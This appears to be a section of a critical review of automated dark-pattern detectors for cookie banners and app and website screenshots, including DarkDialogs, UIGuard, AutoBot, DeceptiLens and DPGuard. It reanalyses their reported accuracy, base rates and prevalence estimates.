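Cookie banners are easier to check automatically because most offer the same few choices. Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods (2023), in *DarkDialogs*, built a system that finds banners and checks them for ten dark patterns. Against hand-labelled data, it was 98.7% accurate at extracting banners and 99% accurate at classifying dark patterns. It collected 2,417 banners from 10,992 websites and detected 3,744 dark patterns in them.

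*Measure cookie setting behaviour of web pages showing cookie privacy warnings* (Kirkman, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, describes what appears to be the same system. The system first gathers page elements that might be a banner, partly using lists made for ad blockers, and ranks them by features such as the phrase "we use cookies". It then uses keywords to sort the buttons and switches into types, such as those for accepting, refusing or seeing more options. Next, it clicks some of the buttons and compares the browser's cookies before and after. Finally, it applies a fixed rule for each dark pattern.

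One rule flags banners that have an accept button but no way to refuse or see other options. Another flags banners that cover more than 60% of the page, and a third flags banners whose text scores 50 or less on a standard readability test. To check for highlighting, the system takes a picture of each button and averages its brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. It reports a dark pattern if the accept button is darker than 170 and the alternatives are lighter. Kirkman chose this threshold during testing and notes that it needs further study.

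The cookie comparison can reveal deception that isn't visible on the page, such as a "reject" button that adds tracking cookies. But a website may need a cookie just to remember that someone refused, so Kirkman counted only cookies that last more than 90 days and contain a value complex enough to identify a user.

The 99% accuracy is less surprising because the rules require little judgement. Any close button counts as a dark pattern, because users can't tell what it does to their cookies, and so does any button that leads to more options. Validating these results mostly means checking that the software found the button. In the thesis, this was done by reviewing the system's own answers, which may have encouraged agreement. Kirkman left five other patterns to human judgement, including poorly labelled switches and refuse buttons worded to make people feel guilty.

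Soe, Santos and Slavkovik (2022), in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, tried to detect broader categories of dark patterns and reported what they call a negative result. They used data from 300 news websites in English or Scandinavian languages. For each banner, two reviewers had independently recorded whether it involved nagging (repeated interruptions), obstruction, sneaking, interface interference or forced action. A category was "confirmed" if both reviewers found it, "possible" if one did, and absent if neither did.

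Soe and colleagues described each banner with ten features, including its position, whether it blocked the page, the number of words on the options page, the number of clicks needed to refuse everything, and whether the accept option and its alternative were the same kind of element. For two of the features, software scored how positive or negative the reviewers' written comments about clarity were. They trained a separate model for each category, and each model combined many small decision trees.

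| Category | Model's accuracy | Share of all banners with the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | 72% | 76% (absent) |
| Sneaking | 69% | 62% (absent) |
| Forced action | 63% | 60% (absent) |
| Interface interference | 57% | 45% (confirmed) |
| Obstruction | 50% | 43% (confirmed) |

Soe and colleagues compare these results with the 33% expected from random guessing. A program that always gives the most common label is a tougher baseline, and it would do slightly better than the model on nagging and only slightly worse on forced action. The test set contained only about 100 banners, so differences of a few points mean little.

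They attribute much of the failure to the labels. In 121 of the 300 banners, only one of the two reviewers found obstruction, and the reviewers never both found sneaking in the same banner. The categories were too general for cookie banners, and nagging happens over time, so it is hard to capture in a description of one banner. The method was also impractical because some features required a person to look at the banner, and that person could have looked for dark patterns directly. None of the ten features recorded a button's colour or size, so the model had little evidence of interface interference.

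In *Automatic detection of manipulative Consent Management Platforms*, Pedersen, Guribye and Slavkovik addressed two of these problems by extracting the features with software and defining five patterns specifically for consent banners.

The difference between DarkDialogs' 99% and these much lower scores probably comes more from the task than the technology. Checking whether a banner meets a precise rule is much easier than predicting whether two people will independently call it obstructive.

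### What has improved since

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, extended the earlier rules to nine more patterns. Their system, UMBRA, compares the cookies present when the page loads with those present after a user accepts, refuses or closes the banner. It also counts the clicks needed for each choice and checks whether users can withdraw consent later.

On about 500 labelled websites, UMBRA's F1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.997 across seven of the new patterns. The top score was for banners that don't explain what a cookie is, but there were 490 of these, so a program that flagged every banner would have scored about 0.99. Scores for the rarer patterns are more informative. UMBRA reached 0.91 for banners that charge a fee to refuse tracking (there were 26) and 0.96 for those that make refusing take more clicks than accepting. One researcher labelled the websites from images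 that UMBRA had captured, and a second checked a tenth of them.

Singh and colleagues also found that 58% of domains still set third-party cookies, which come from other companies, after a user refused cookies. This is better evidence of a fake refusal than a match on UMBRA's own rule, which any remaining cookie can trigger, even one that only records the refusal.

Fixed rules need regular updating. Singh and colleagues had to add informal button labels such as "I am ok" to their keyword lists. They also no longer found any banners with only an accept button, a change they attribute to large fines.

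Language models could reduce this work because they can often interpret an unfamiliar label from its context. Some of Guo and colleagues' shopping agents already read lists of page elements, but that study measured whether agents avoided dark patterns, so its results can't be compared directly with detectors' F1 scores. Progress on cookie banners has been clearest in testing what happens after a click.

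### What these detectors would find on the cancellation page

A text classifier would have to label the invented cancellation page and the fair version with two equal buttons the same way, because their words are identical. It would probably flag neither, since neither contains the usual language of scarcity or urgency. The features that Soe and colleagues used wouldn't separate the pages either, because on each page both options are buttons visible without scrolling.

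A program can detect visual differences between a cookie banner's accept and reject buttons by reading the page's style rules. In *Dark Patterns in the Interaction with Cookie Banners*, Hausner and Gertz (2021) worked with about 2,800 German banners, training a classifier to recognise the buttons and then comparing their style information. They describe the method as reliable but give no accuracy figures. Gundelach and Herrmann (2023), in *Cookiescanner*, detected differences in button colour in most cases but had more trouble finding the option to decline.

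Suppose a "Keep my plan" button measures 320 by 64 pixels and a "Continue to cancel" button measures 110 by 32, so the first has almost six times the area of the second. If their average brightness values are 90 and 225, they fall on opposite sides of the DarkDialogs threshold of 170. The DarkDialogs highlighting rule would then apply if the system treated "Keep my plan" as the accept button. Two identical buttons would not trigger the rule.

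These measurements show that one option is more prominent, but not that the design works against the user. On a page for permanently deleting someone's photos, a large "Keep my photos" button could be a sensible safeguard against accidents. Someone building a cookie-banner detector can assume that the company wants people to accept. On other pages, the detector has to identify which option benefits the company, and keywords written for cookie banners are unlikely to help.

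Text can be better evidence than appearance when an obstacle lies outside the page. Hausner and Gertz expected difficult cancellation to be hard to detect, since a company may not mention at sign-up that customers have to cancel by post. But *Dark Patterns at Scale* found 31 shops that made cancelling hard. One disclosed only in its terms of service that members had to phone to cancel, so a detector would need to open that document.

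Style rules also don't always match what appears on the screen. A button may be an image, whose colours the rules don't record, or another element may cover part of it. Kirkman avoided the first problem by measuring brightness from a picture of the button.

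## Detectors that look at screenshots

A screenshot records the page as the browser drew it, which avoids the mismatch between style rules and what appears on screen. But it contains only pixels, so a detector has to find the buttons and read the text before it can judge them. The earliest systems did this and then applied hand-written rules. Later ones used an object detector trained on labelled images, or passed the screen to a language model or a vision-language model.

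### Hand-written rules

Mansur, Salma and colleagues (2023) based *AidUI* on the observation that many dark patterns come with recognisable cues. A pop-up that nags people to rate an app, for instance, usually contains stars and the word "rate". They sorted dark patterns into 27 types and designed AidUI to detect the ten with the clearest cues on a single screen. They left out types such as sneaking an item into someone's basket, which usually takes several screens to notice.

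AidUI first looks for six kinds of icon, including stars, thumbs and the small symbols that mark advertisements. Few labelled examples existed, so Mansur and colleagues pasted 16 versions of the icons at random sizes and positions onto 1,020 app screens to make 16,320 training images. Separate software reads the text and records the position of each piece.

AidUI then compares the text with a list of word patterns, such as "only [number] in stock", and analyses the colour and size of the pieces that match. A piece counts as dark if at least 65% of its pixels fall in the darker half of the brightness scale, and as bright if at least 65% fall in the lighter half. AidUI also compares each piece's width and height with those of its neighbours. The score for a dark pattern rises if the piece's words match, if words nearby also match, if its brightness is the opposite of its neighbours', and if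 its size differs from theirs. Any relevant icon counts for a fifth of the final score. Because AidUI only analyses the colour and size of matching text, it can't flag a pair of buttons by colour and size alone if their labels match nothing on the list.

The test set, ContextDP, has 501 screenshots of apps and websites. Of these, 258 contain 301 dark patterns in total and 243 contain none. AidUI had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.65, and it raised false alarms on 36 of the 243 clean screens. It did best on messages about stock, demand, deadlines and other customers' purchases, with an average F1 of about 0.82 across five such types. Text classifiers already find most of these. Its F1 was 0.50 for "attention distraction", which covers an option made much larger or brighter than its alternative, but there were only 13 cases.

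Mansur and colleagues also ran AidUI with some parts switched off. Text alone gave an F1 of 0.40. Adding colour raised this only to 0.42, while adding size and position instead of colour raised it to 0.63. Colour may have helped so little because the measure was crude. A strong blue and a medium grey can both count as dark.

*Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents UIGuard, a more elaborate system for phone apps. One neural network finds the elements on the screen, and others classify the icons and determine whether a checkbox is ticked. UIGuard takes the most common colour in an element as its background, and the colour that differs most from it as the text colour. It then groups related elements by their type, size, position and wording, and applies its rules.

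UIGuard reports a false hierarchy only if the options in a group differ strongly in colour and one of them contains a phrase such as "no thanks", "not now", "skip" or "cancel". The second condition is meant to establish malicious intent by checking that one option is a refusal.

Two people labelled 6,352 screens from 1,023 Android apps, taken from a collection that dates from 2016. They found 1,660 dark patterns of 14 types, and their agreement on the type had a kappa of 0.89. The UIGuard detector had a micro-average F1 of 0.79 and a macro-average F1 of 0.82.

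Both averages are higher than the scores for most individual types. Small close buttons made up 684 of the 1,660 cases, and UIGuard scored 0.97 on them. Without them, the micro average would be about 0.67, based on the precision and recall reported for each type. The macro average appears to cover four broad strategies rather than the 14 types. One of those strategies had a single example in the data, which UIGuard got right, so that one screen determined a quarter of the average. A macro average over the 14 types would also be about 0.67.

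False hierarchies were among the harder types to detect. UIGuard found 45% of the 273 cases, with a precision of 0.65. The most useful visual cue was the standard icon that advertising networks attach to their adverts. Searching for it raised the macro F1 from 0.53 to 0.79, while the final addition, comparing colours within groups, raised it by only 0.01.

AidUI and UIGuard are now mostly of historical interest. Both depend on lists of phrases, so they miss a familiar message when it is worded differently. Other researchers have since retested both tools on new data, and the next section covers those results.

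### Training on labelled boxes

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around objects. It can pick up shapes and colours that nobody wrote a rule for. YOLO, short for "you only look once", is a family of fast detectors that predict all the boxes and their labels in a single pass over the image.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection*, trained YOLOv12x, a recent version of YOLO, on 4,066 screenshots from 194 platforms in South Korea and abroad. The model processes about 40 images a second, fast enough to run while someone browses. It scored 92.8% mAP@50 on the validation set. This measure counts a predicted box as correct if it has the right class label and overlaps the human-drawn box by at least 50%, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is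 precision averaged across levels of recall and then across classes.

The 92.8% measures how well the system finds five kinds of interface element: buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. Jang and colleagues interpret it as detecting dark-pattern elements more than nine times out of ten, but none of the five is a dark pattern. A misleading button and an ordinary one have the same label, so the figure doesn't measure whether the system can distinguish them. The checkbox class also doesn't record whether the box is ticked, and a detector would need that information to find a preselected option.

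The scores for individual classes also matter if another program will use the boxes. The system missed about one in five buttons (78% recall). The class totals add up to 4,913, barely more than one per screenshot. If these are counts of boxes, many buttons in the data are probably unlabeled, since most pages contain several.

An object detector could learn more if annotators drew a box around each pair of unequal buttons, labeled it a false hierarchy, and included plenty of fair pairs for contrast. It might then learn what unequal pairs usually look like, but it would still struggle to tell which option benefits the company, since that depends on what the button text means.

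### AutoBot and its table of elements

In *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, Nayak, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use an object detector only to find the parts of a page, and a language model to classify them. Their system, AutoBot, converts a screenshot into a table called an ElementMap. Each row contains a piece of text, its element type, box coordinates and text size, and the background and text colours. The language model reads the table and gives each row a category, a more specific type and a reason.

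The object detector distinguishes seven types of element, including ticked and unticked checkboxes. Nayak and colleagues trained it on synthetic pages because existing collections had noisy labels or did not suit websites. GPT-4 produced 2,500 website ideas, and v0 built three versions of each. Rendering these in several visual styles gave about 62,000 screenshots. The code that drew each element also supplied its label. On real screenshots with 5,879 hand-labelled elements, the detector reached an F1 of 0.91. Molmo, a vision-language model, scored 0.57 on the same task, mainly because it missed more than half of the elements.

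Nayak and colleagues converted the screenshot into text mainly because vision-language models were poor at saying where things were on the page and made mistakes about colour. For example, GPT-4.5 wrongly judged a "Reject All" button to be less prominent than its neighbour, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described two matching buttons as visually distinct. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. Nayak and colleagues also avoided page code, because it varies a lot between sites and a large site's code may not fit into a model's input.

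In early trials the language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, found the dark patterns but also flagged many harmless elements. Nayak and colleagues added a second step, in which a model trained to reason at length rechecks everything the first one flagged. They report that this greatly reduced false alarms.

The researchers tested the full AutoBot system on 1,152 websites. About half came from the 2019 crawl of shopping sites, and the rest were popular sites of all kinds. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 sites, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.89, and then divided the others between them. AutoBot had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.93.

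A University of Wisconsin-Madison news article, *New tool illuminates dark website patterns designed to scam you*, describes this result as 93% accuracy. The figure is an F1 score for individual page elements, and it measures only how well AutoBot recognised elements as part of a dark pattern, regardless of type. The difference matters because about 93% of the labelled elements were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 93% accurate. AutoBot's accuracy, calculated from its precision and recall, was about 99%.

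Sending every page to Gemini is costly and raises privacy concerns, so Nayak and colleagues also trained two smaller models to imitate its answers. The larger one, Qwen, can run on an ordinary computer. They used the smaller one, T5, in a browser extension that highlights dark patterns as people browse. The table compares the systems' overall scores with their scores on designs that make one option more prominent than another.

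| System | Overall F1 | F1 for unequal prominence | Cases of unequal prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AidUI | 0.65 | 0.50 | 13 |
| UIGuard | 0.79 | 0.53 | 273 |
| AutoBot with Gemini | 0.93 | 0.83 | 143 |
| AutoBot with Qwen | 0.84 | 0.47 | 143 |
| AutoBot with T5 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 143 |

Only the three versions of AutoBot are directly comparable, because AidUI and UIGuard were tested on different data and got credit only when they named the type of dark pattern. Performance drops sharply for the smaller models. T5's overall score is close to Qwen's, but only about one in ten of its alarms about unequal prominence was right. The browser extension's warnings about a page like the cancellation example would be much less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

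### DeceptiLens and its justifications

A vision-language model can also examine the screenshot directly. *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (2025) describes DPGuard, in which a classifier first decides whether a screen contains any dark pattern and a vision-language model then names the type. *DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on whether the model can justify its verdicts.

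DeceptiLens gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a screenshot and a question about one type of dark pattern, such as whether the screen contains a bad default. Before the model answers, the system searches Gray and colleagues' ontology of dark patterns and a paper by Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar on what makes them objectionable, then adds a relevant definition or example to the prompt. The model lists features that someone could check on the screen, assesses them step by step, and gives a conclusion and a quotation from one of the sources.

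Kocyigit and colleagues recruited 14 researchers who had published on dark patterns. Three of them judged each screenshot, answering the same question as the model. They were unanimous on about 72% of the screenshots, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.57. The paper reports the model's accuracy as 88.67% where the experts were unanimous, 57.14% where they were split, and 90.54% overall. The overall figure can't be right, because it is higher than the accuracy on both parts. The overall precision (89.09%) and recall (84.48%) can't be right either, since each falls outside the range of the scores for the two parts. The scores for the two parts do fit the following results for 74 screenshots, which are added together in the last column.

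| | Experts unanimous | Experts split | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 53 | 21 | 74 |
| Dark patterns the model found | 38 of 38 | 11 of 13 | 49 of 51 |
| Clean screenshots the model flagged | 6 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 13 of 23 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 57% | 80% |

The model rarely missed a dark pattern, but it flagged more than half of the screenshots that most of the experts considered clean. Where the experts were split, it did no better than chance, given how often it answered yes. The test was small, and some of the clean examples deliberately resembled dark patterns, so the false alarm rate on ordinary pages could be lower. But a full check of a page would require asking about many types of dark pattern in turn, and each question could raise another false alarm.

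Each expert also rated five of the model's explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The median was 5 for clarity and correctness, and 4 for completeness and verifiability (whether the explanation gave concrete details that a reader could check). These high medians are consistent with the system being wrong about one screenshot in five, because a median of 5 requires only about half the ratings to be 5, and many of the other explanations could have been poor.

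Interviews with five of the experts, along with their written remarks, show how an explanation could read well and still be wrong. One explanation relied on a checkbox being ticked when the screenshot showed it unticked. Others described the screen correctly but assumed that a claim on it was false. One expert pointed out that the model could not determine this from a screenshot, which is a particular problem for countdown timers. Another objected to the phrase "may make users feel" because it is so cautious that it might always be true.

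A good explanation is only partial evidence for a verdict. If the explanation is that one button is blue and the other pale grey, a reader can check the colours in seconds, and an error is a good reason to reject the verdict. But correct colours don't establish that the design misleads anyone. An explanation also covers only what the model was asked about or detected. Sun and colleagues found that their agent's explanations were accurate for every type of dark pattern, even though it missed many cases that depended on several steps.

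The quotations from academic papers may even have made errors harder to catch. Some experts said they trusted an explanation because they knew the paper it cited, while another wondered whether the cited paper existed. Kocyigit and colleagues worry that users would accept such references without reading them. One remedy they discuss is to have people make their own assessment before seeing the model's, although people may find this annoying.

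### The cancellation page in three pipelines

Suppose again that the blue "Keep my plan" button measures 320 by 64 pixels and the grey "Continue to cancel" button measures 110 by 32.

UIGuard would first have to find both buttons and put them in the same group. The difference in size could prevent this, because the grouping treats elements of similar size as more closely related. If UIGuard did group them, its rule for a false hierarchy would apply, because the colours differ strongly and one label contains the word "cancel". The fair page would pass, since its buttons have the same colour. But the word list doesn't reliably show which option benefits the company. UIGuard would also flag a page that asks someone to confirm a payment with a bright "Pay now" button and a faint "Cancel".

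The YOLOv12x system would draw two boxes and label each one "button". It would give the same labels on the fair page. The coordinates would differ, and another program could use them to compare the boxes' sizes, but the system itself doesn't do this. Its output also leaves out the colours.

AutoBot would produce a table something like this one, in which the values are invented.

| Element | Text | Box (left, top, right, bottom) | Text size | Background | Text colour |
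|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Your plan renews on 3 May | 440, 300, 840, 324 | 24 | White | Black |
| Button | Keep my plan | 480, 400, 800, 464 | 26 | Blue | White |
| Button | Continue to cancel | 585, 490, 695, 522 | 11 | Pale grey | Grey |

A language model could infer from the last two rows that the page favours staying, and would probably label the difference a "nudge", AutoBot's term for steering someone towards a choice. The two rows for the fair page would have matching sizes and colours. The model could also work out what each choice means from the surrounding text, so it might recognise that a large "Keep my photos" button on a deletion page is a reasonable safeguard. Nayak and colleagues didn't test this distinction directly.

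Nayak and colleagues excluded "hard to cancel" from their classification because a single screenshot can't show it. AutoBot would therefore not report that cancelling was difficult, even if it took many pages.

### What the conversion to text keeps and loses

The two cancellation pages have identical transcripts but different ElementMaps, even though an ElementMap is also text. An overseer who reads only text can therefore detect a false hierarchy, as long as the text includes sizes and colours. The table is also short, and each row points to a place on the page, so a person can check a verdict against the screenshot. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison article, AutoBot's developers think that removing irrelevant detail helps the language model focus.

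An ElementMap omits anything it has no column for, including pictures, shadows, borders and movement. It would miss both the animation and the warning icons in the FTC's case against Amazon. The object detector also has no category for sliders or date pickers, though Nayak and colleagues say that dark patterns rarely use them.

The entries that remain can be wrong. AutoBot treats the second most common colour in a box as the text colour, which could easily be wrong for words printed over a photograph. The language model can't detect such a mistake because it never receives the screenshot. If the text reader missed the faint words "Continue to cancel", the table would describe a page with only one option. Similarly, some of Guo and colleagues' shopping agents never received the label on a disguised advertisement.

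Judging by one comparison, mistakes about element types have little effect on AutoBot's F1 score. Nayak and colleagues corrected the types by hand on 200 websites before passing the tables to Gemini, and the F1 was 0.92. The fully automatic system scored 0.93 on the larger set of sites. However, the scores appear to count rows of the table, so a misleading image left out of the table would not count as a miss.

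A better test would give one model the screenshots and the tables separately and compare its scores. Nayak and colleagues show examples of vision-language models misjudging colours, but they don't report that comparison. They ran DPGuard on their websites, where its macro average was only 0.35. But DPGuard uses different models and a different classification of dark patterns, which they had to translate into their own, so we can't attribute the gap to the conversion to tables alone.

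Any text-based overseer of images needs someone to decide in advance which visual features to record, and people will usually choose features based on tricks they already know about. If a company made its cancel button drift slowly across the screen, AutoBot's table would list an ordinary button until somebody added a column for movement. A single screenshot wouldn't show the drift either, so checking for it would take a video or several screenshots of the same page.

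## What the accuracy figures mean

*50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* retested AidUI and UIGuard in 2025 alongside its own system, DPGuard. Both older tools scored lower than in their original papers. The study's tables also show how much a score depends on the mix of pages tested, which makes many published scores hard to compare.

### A retest of the older tools

The researchers merged the screenshots used for both tools with an older set of app screens, then added 1,666 new ones. The resulting collection covers 2017 to 2024 and has 6,725 images, 5,269 from phone apps and 1,456 from websites. About half of the images (3,348) contain dark patterns, with 7,044 cases of 21 types.

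DPGuard's classifier is ResNet101, an image-recognition network that the researchers retrained for this task. To limit the cost of GPT-4o, the system uses it to name the type of dark pattern only on screens that ResNet101 has flagged.

The researchers used automatic mutation to improve GPT-4o's instructions. They started with a plain request to look for dark patterns and had the model rewrite it by rephrasing it, adding steps such as checking colours, or deleting steps that might mislead. They tried each version on about 100 screenshots, kept the best 15 and generated more from the best of those. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o's micro F1 for naming the type of dark pattern rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, and macro F1 from 0.35 to 0.41.

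| Detector | Screens | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGuard | Apps | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| UIGuard | Apps | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| AidUI | Apps | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| DPGuard | Websites | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| AidUI | Websites | 0.32 | 0.07 |

UIGuard has no website score because it was built for apps. Its macro F1 is low mainly because it covers only 12 of the 21 types, and unsupported types count as zero. Over those 12 types, UIGuard averages 0.46 and DPGuard 0.51. UIGuard scores higher on six of them, including small close buttons (0.94 to DPGuard's 0.49). About three-quarters of the app screens came from UIGuard's own collection, which may have helped it.

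Coverage doesn't explain AidUI's result. AidUI scored 0.02 for false hierarchies on websites, across 320 cases. Mansur and colleagues reported 0.50 for a similar type in the tool's original test, but from only 13 cases.

### What raises a pooled score

DPGuard's micro F1 includes "no dark pattern" as a category. On apps, that category accounts for 3,018 of the 7,114 labels, and DPGuard scores 0.98 on it. The table shows some of the other categories.

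| Category | App cases | F1 on apps | Website cases | F1 on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dark pattern | 3,018 | 0.98 | 359 | 0.82 |
| Disguised adverts | 883 | 0.85 | 256 | 0.81 |
| False hierarchy | 559 | 0.65 | 320 | 0.44 |
| Preselection | 356 | 0.55 | 413 | 0.28 |
| Forced continuity (charges that start after a free trial) | 48 | 0.71 | 26 | 0.34 |
| Watching adverts to unlock features | 67 | 0 | 0 | – |
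| Obstacles to comparing prices | 7 | 0 | 27 | 0.24 |

Without the clean screens, the micro F1 would be roughly 0.55 on apps and 0.46 on websites. These are estimates, since the study doesn't list the number of alarms in each category. They suggest that more than half of the apparent gap between apps and websites comes from the large number of clean app screens.

Rare categories aren't always hard to detect, as the 0.71 for forced continuity shows. But DPGuard scored zero on price-comparison obstacles in apps, and this barely affects its micro average because there were only seven cases.

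One problem with a macro average is that it depends on which categories are on the list. The researchers dropped two of the 21 types from the evaluation for lack of examples, but the published average divides by 22 (the 21 types plus "no dark pattern"). Dividing by the 20 that remain raises DPGuard's macro F1 on apps from 0.44 to 0.48. A longer list would lower the score. Li and colleagues found that eight tools together covered only 31 of their 68 types, so even if the tools detected those 31 perfectly, their combined macro F1 over the full list would be 0.46.

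DPGuard's 0.73 may also be too high. The researchers set aside a fifth of the images to test the filter and used the rest to train and tune it. But the overall results cover nearly every label in the collection, including all the clean screens, so DPGuard appears to have been tested partly on images used to train its filter. This would explain why it does so well on clean app screens, since the filter alone scored only 0.88 on clean screens that were not in its training data.

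The filter might also have learned to recognize where a screenshot came from. UIGuard's collection of Android screens supplied 82% of the clean images. The new images from lists of popular apps and websites include 722 screens with dark patterns and only two without. A network could do fairly well on this data by flagging newer-looking screens, and the study doesn't test for that.

### F1 scores from different mixes of pages

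The study also compares models for the filter, which only detects whether a screen contains any dark pattern. ResNet101, a smaller, specially trained network, has an F1 of 0.88 and GPT-4o has 0.52, but these scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different mixes of pages.

This can be worked out from the published figures. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean pages that a detector wrongly flags. If *s* is the share of test pages that contain a dark pattern, then:

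precision = *s* × recall / (*s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false-alarm rate)

Rearranging gives the ratio of dark pages to clean ones:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = precision × false-alarm rate / ((1 − precision) × recall)

GPT-4o has a precision of 0.381 and a recall of 0.800. It correctly passed 75.2% of clean screens, so its false-alarm rate is 0.248. These figures imply a ratio of dark to clean test cases of 0.191, so about 16% of its test cases were dark. ResNet101 has a precision of 0.864, a recall of 0.884 and a false-alarm rate of 0.130, which imply a ratio of 0.931 and a dark share of 48%.

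With recall and the false-alarm rate held fixed, each detector's F1 can be recalculated for the same 48% share.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Implied share of dark cases | Published F1 | F1 at a 48% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 88% | 13% | 48% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 25% | 16% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| AidUI | 84% | 54% | 54% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 21% | 16% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
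| UIGuard | 71% | 41% | 22% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

(ResNet101's published F1 is slightly higher than its own precision and recall imply, hence the 0.87.)

Rounding can't explain the different shares, because the other three networks the researchers trained also come out at 48%, and GPT-4o mini matches GPT-4o. The paper's appendix describes a dataset with nearly equal numbers of dark and clean screens, which fits the 48% but not the 16%. A second dataset, for the prompt mutation, has about 160 clean screens and more than 3,300 dark ones, which would put the share near 95%, so it doesn't explain the 16% either.

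When accuracy is recalculated for the same mix, GPT-4o scores higher than AidUI and two of the trained networks, VGG16 (0.72) and DenseNet121 (0.71). ResNet101 still scores higher than GPT-4o, but by 10 points instead of 36. ResNet101 was also trained on images from the same collection, while GPT-4o was given only a prompt. The recalculation assumes that each detector's error rates would be the same on the other mix, which may not hold if the two sets contained different kinds of screen.

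AidUI's false-alarm rate is a warning about moving a detector to new data. On the clean screens in its original test, it was 15%.

### When few pages contain a dark pattern

Even the 48% mix probably differs from what a detector would encounter in use. Suppose ResNet101 examines 1,000 pages with the same recall (0.884) and false-alarm rate (0.130).

| Pages with a dark pattern | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
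|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 442 | 65 | 87% | 0.88 |
| 200 (20%) | 177 | 104 | 63% | 0.74 |
| 50 (5%) | 44 | 124 | 26% | 0.41 |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 129 | 6% | 0.12 |

The detector is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer pages with dark patterns to find and more clean pages that can be flagged by mistake. When 1% of pages have dark patterns, someone checking the alarms would reject about 14 for every real case. For half the alarms to be correct at that share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to 0.9%.

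A detector with 6% precision can still save work. In the last row, a reviewer who checks the 138 flagged pages finds nine of the ten dark patterns without opening the other 862. Such a detector suits the early scans that regulators described to Rossi and Parkin. It would work much less well in a browser extension, because people would probably start ignoring warnings that are usually wrong.

The right row also depends on the practice under investigation. The share of pages with any type of dark pattern might be large, but an agency looking for one illegal practice may need a row much nearer the bottom of the table.

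### What this does to prevalence estimates

The researchers ran DPGuard on popular websites and on a random sample of apps from 2024. They reported dark patterns in 25.7% of the apps and 49.0% of the websites, but these figures are the shares that DPGuard flagged at least once.

Counted by screen, DPGuard flagged 23.6% of app images and 47.3% of website images. If ResNet101's error rates applied, it would flag 13% of screens even if none contained a dark pattern. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

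true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For app images, the corrected figure is (0.236 − 0.130) / (0.884 − 0.130), or about 14%, so almost half of the flagged app screens would be false alarms. For website images, the corrected figure is 45%, close to the raw one, because missed cases nearly cancel the false alarms.

The website result is less reassuring than it looks because the collection has only 359 clean website screens, and DPGuard did worse on them than on clean app screens. If the false-alarm rate on live websites were 30%, the corrected share would drop to about 30%. But GPT-4o might have cleared some screens that the filter flagged, which would push the estimates back up.

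*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the same correction for AI judges and adds confidence intervals. It measures the judge's error rates on a human-labeled sample, ideally drawn from pages like those in the survey. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. The denominator is 0.75 for ResNet101, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by 1.3 points. With UIGuard's error rates, it would be 0.30, and the same error would move the estimate by 3.3 points.

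The headline figures have no simple correction, because one false alarm on any screen flags the whole app or website. The survey had about 12 images per website. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 13% per image, a clean site with 12 images would have an 81% chance of at least one. DPGuard flagged only 49% of the sites, so its false alarms must cluster on certain sites or be rarer than 13%, and the published data can't show which. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor customer transactions, similarly warns against mixing error rates measured on one unit with alarms counted on another.

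Another problem with the 25.7% figure for apps is that it divides 246 flagged apps by 958, although only 770 had usable screenshots. Dividing by 770 gives 32%. The 25.7% could therefore be too high or too low, and the safest reading of both headline figures is that dark patterns are common in popular software.

A lack of alarms can be just as hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* points out that if a judge never raises an alarm, no correction can recover the true rate from its results. DPGuard scored zero for apps that make people watch adverts to unlock features, so if it found none in a survey, we would still know almost nothing about how many there are.

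### Newer benchmarks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models do better. The closest thing to a newer retest is *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with DPGuard. Its new system, DPAgent, uses a browsing agent to explore a website and passes screenshots to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from March 2025. The test set has 418 screenshots from 40 websites. Five experts labelled 233 of them clean and found 282 cases of seven types of privacy-related dark pattern in the other 185.

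| Detector | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPAgent | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| DPGuard | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| AidUI | 0.43 | 0.19 |

This comparison is fairer than the 2025 one in one respect, because it leaves out categories a tool doesn't support. It still favours DPAgent, since the experts who labelled the test set also helped write the definitions and examples that guide DPAgent's model. Some categories are very small, including preselection with eight cases and a forced-consent category with six.

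The micro F1 again counts clean pages as a category. The published figures imply that DPAgent named 344 dark patterns and got 243 right, a precision of 71%. They also imply an F1 of about 0.78 on dark patterns alone.

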